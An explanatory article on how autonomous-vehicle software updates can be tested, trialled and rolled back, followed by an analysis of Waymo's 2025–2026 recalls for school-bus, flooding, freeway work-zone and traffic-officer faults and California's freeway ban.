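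The new network also needs fresh test data, since a candidate chosen for its score on an old test set may have scored well by chance. At five pedestrian encounters a mile, a fleet the size of Waymo's reaches 1.5 million encounters in about half a day. Collecting new recordings is therefore easy, and most of the work is labelling them accurately.

The next step is silent running, in which the new software receives live sensor data but the old software still drives. Suppose the two detectors disagree about one pedestrian encounter in 100,000. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would produce about 200 disagreements, few enough for people to review every one. If the old detector was right in 40 of them, the update has introduced two new misses per million encounters, the example company's entire limit. Silent running can't reveal pedestrians that both detectors miss. It also gives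 little information about new driving behaviour, because the new software's decisions are not carried out and their results can't be observed.

The company then installs the update in a few cars and gradually adds more. A small trial can easily miss a fault, as Waymo's school bus fault shows. According to NHTSA, police or school authorities issued 12 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A week's trial in 5 percent of the fleet would have covered 100,000 miles, with about a one-in-twelve chance of a citation. Violations that nobody cited were probably more common, so a company that searches its own recordings for them could have a considerably better chance of finding the fault.

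During the trial, the company should be ready to go back to the old release and should decide in advance which results would make it do so. Rollback works only if the old release doesn't have the same fault. It could have removed the school bus fault, although Waymo wrote a correction instead. The freeway fault that Waymo reported in June 2026 would have remained after a rollback, because the affected software dated back to March 2022. A company in that position can only restrict where its cars drive until it has a remedy.

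### What Waymo's recalls identify

Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software remotely, so a recall need not take any cars off the road. A recall can also come long after the software is corrected. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 driving systems running software older than its 7 November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

Five later recalls involve different parts of the driving task:

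| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | What Waymo identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop for a school bus, then drive on too soon | Prediction and planning |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for deep water but not stop | The response, after the car had detected the water |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed through freeway work zones | Planning, perception or both |
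| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and stay in it | The behaviour, with no cause in published accounts |
| 26E087, November 2026 | 4,488 | Drive on after an officer had signalled it to stop | A temporary loss of sight of the officer |

In its filings for the first three, Waymo described the defects but left the field for the cause blank. It did not attribute any of them to incomplete training data or the order of training. But a certifier can't rule out that training contributed, because a learned component may have made the prediction or failed to recognise the work zone.

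### School buses

Waymo's software includes a function that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August 2025 release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had usually identified the need to stop, so a test that counted only missed buses would probably have missed the fault.

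The filing describes Waymo's monitoring after release in unusual detail. Staff later traced the first known case to 22 September. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after comparing the violations with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

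NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about one car. The Austin school district later reported 19 violations, including one just after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. The district said that at least five violations happened after Waymo had reported a correction, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not have received the correction yet, since installation took almost two weeks.

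That can't explain what happened on 12 January 2026. A Waymo without passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped correctly, but the assistant's answer was wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the Waymo might be excused if it were compared with average drivers, but it would not be if it were compared with careful and competent ones.

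In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to know what caused those later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo responded that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. It also supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

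The fact that most incidents came after the remedy doesn't by itself show that it failed, because the fleet has driven roughly ten times as far since the remedy as it did between mid-September 2025 and the remedy. Even if the remedy had prevented four out of five violations per mile, about two-thirds of the incidents would have come after it. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the number of violations per school bus encounter before and after it. The agency also has to separate incidents with the original cause from those with a new one, as the January case shows.

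### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The error was in how the car responded to the hazard after detecting it.

Waymo restricted the fleet's operating conditions the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. It told reporters that nobody had been hurt and that it had reviewed similar situations, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Later in the spring, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways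 after construction zone incidents*.

### Freeway work zones and California's ban

In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, one passenger said that his car sped up among construction signs and that police chased it.

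Waymo said the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. The remedy improved recognition of work zones, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected a possible work zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and at the end of July its cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

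Thirteen known failures are too few to test such a remedy properly. If the corrected software handled reconstructions of all 13, Waymo could be 95 percent confident only that it would fail in fewer than about one in five similar situations. Even that estimate assumes the 13 cases are independent, but seven cars made the mistake in one area on one day, and cars with identical software are likely to repeat a mistake wherever they encounter the same cones.

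Waymos again entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from 1 October. Three of these entries were on 9 November, three days after the company changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

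California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after the May incidents. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended its freeway service in other states as well and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

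The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, including around construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has described what the cars must be able to do but has not set a failure rate they must meet. A useful demonstration would include many closures with different layouts, lighting and signs, none of them used by Waymo's engineers to develop the corrections.

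Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. A spokesperson called the month's two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

### Officers directing traffic

Like 26E086, the other recall filed that day, 26E087, covers all 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

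According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the filing, an officer waved the car to a stop on 8 May, and passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began installing the fix in mid-September, four months after the crash.

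The car had recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, so it might have passed a test on single images. But it stopped following the instruction once it could no longer see the officer. The published accounts don't establish whether the fault lay in tracking or planning. The Tempe car also lost information it had already gathered. Testers can look for both faults by hiding an object partway through an encounter and checking what the software still takes into account.

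### Other operators

Waymo has the largest driverless fleet in the United States, and its long list of recalls partly reflects how much its cars drive. Other companies' early services also attract scrutiny. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. BGR reports that NHTSA had earlier investigated Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports. Neither an investigation nor a count of incidents shows which component failed. Comparing two companies' records also requires knowing how far their cars drove and in what conditions.
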